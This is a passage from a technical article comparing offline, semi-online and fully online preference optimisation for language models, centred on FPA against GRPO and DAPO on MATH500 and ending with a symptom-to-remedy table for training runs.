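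Fresh responses also have to be labelled. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) finds that iterative DPO, which repeats sampling, labelling and training in rounds, consistently beats offline DPO, but that its main overhead is repeated generation and annotation. The paper's iterative version first fits a separate preference model to the offline pairs, so that model could also explain some of the gain.

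The model that judges responses can also become less reliable as the policy changes. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), which uses a small model to label preferences for a larger one, warns that moving this method online may give poor results unless the labelling model adapts to the changing policy. Checking final answers in mathematics avoids this problem, so resampling is safer there than in open-ended writing.

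### FPA against GRPO and DAPO

The revised FPA paper compares its method with fully online training. Oh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same MATH problems with GRPO and with DAPO. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that allows larger increases in a token's probability and keeps sampling until every problem in the batch has both correct and incorrect solutions. On two H200 GPUs, FPA took about 3 hours to reach 73 per cent on MATH500, compared with about 17 hours for online training.

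Generating solutions explains much of the difference. FPA trains on at most 96,000 stored solutions and can reuse them. The online runs lasted up to 1,500 steps, with a batch size of 128 and eight solutions per problem. They therefore generated up to 192,000 solutions if the batch size is measured in solutions, or about 1.5 million if it is measured in problems, not including DAPO's extra sampling.

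The 73 per cent threshold favours FPA, though, because it is close to the most that FPA can reach on this model: its three seeds finished at 74.50, 73.17 and 72.22 per cent on MATH500. We also can't tell from the time taken to reach 73 per cent how much further online training would improve. The paper tested six values of $\lambda$ on this model, and six 3-hour runs would take about as long as the 17-hour run, though online methods need tuning too.

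A semi-online run would be a stronger baseline. Refreshing the responses every 100 updates would avoid much of the synchronisation in GRPO and DAPO, and it did not reduce accuracy in the Llama experiment. The 3-to-17 comparison is good evidence that FPA can reach a decent result with little compute, but it does not show whether FPA needs less compute than a few rounds of resampling.

### Responses that no weight can supply

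A response outside the dataset has no score in the update, so a weight has nothing to multiply.

In mathematics, such gaps begin with data collection. Suppose the starting model solves a problem 2 per cent of the time. FPA's procedure discards the problem if eight sampled solutions are all wrong, which has a probability of $0.98^8$, or 85 per cent. Later in training, the policy may solve it 20 per cent of the time because of what it learned from other problems. Eight new samples would then contain at least one correct solution 83 per cent of the time, so the model could start to learn from the problem, but reweighting a fixed dataset cannot add it back.

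As the policy abandons its old errors, it can also fall into new ones that the reference policy rarely made, and only new samples would bring these into the loss. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) supports this theoretically by analysing a form of DPO that draws every new batch from the current policy, so that coverage improves during training. Problems that the policy never solves still require solutions from a stronger model, or training on easier problems first.

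Reweighting and resampling could also be combined, though this is untested. If fresh data is sampled every 100 updates, the policy may move so little between batches that the extrapolated weights barely differ from the current ones, and the Llama results suggest that no correction is necessary at that interval. With 1,000 or more updates between batches, extrapolated weights might let each batch stay useful for longer. The natural reference for the extrapolation would be the policy that generated the latest batch, so that the forecast uses recent movement.

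### Matching the remedy to the symptom

Using the table requires plotting the two log-ratios separately and regularly checking accuracy on sampled answers. Its order is a judgement based on cost and the evidence above, and has not been tested.

| Symptom | First remedy to try | When to add extrapolated weights | When to resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drops below the starting model early in the run | Lower the learning rate | Not yet, as there is little movement to extrapolate | If slower runs also fail |
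| Both log-ratios fall while accuracy keeps rising | None | Not needed | When accuracy levels off |
| Accuracy peaks, then drops while both log-ratios keep falling | Keep the best checkpoint, then try several strengths of KL penalty | If the KL penalty falls short and the weights on incorrect solutions shrink only after accuracy drops | If the corrected run peaks no higher |
| Accuracy is flat, the chosen log-ratio falls and the cosine exceeds the ratio of the norms | Off-RL or SimPER in place of DPO, or a KL penalty | If the rejected coefficient stays too high relative to the chosen one | If accuracy stays flat after the chosen log-ratio stabilises |
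| A chat model trained with DPO hardly changes its answers | Lower $\beta$ in small steps, or update the reference policy | Not suitable, as they usually shrink DPO's coefficients sooner | If a reliable judge can label new responses |
| The policy makes new errors, or many problems have no correct stored solution | Resample | Only between refreshes, if these are far apart | At once, then about every 100 updates if generation is affordable |
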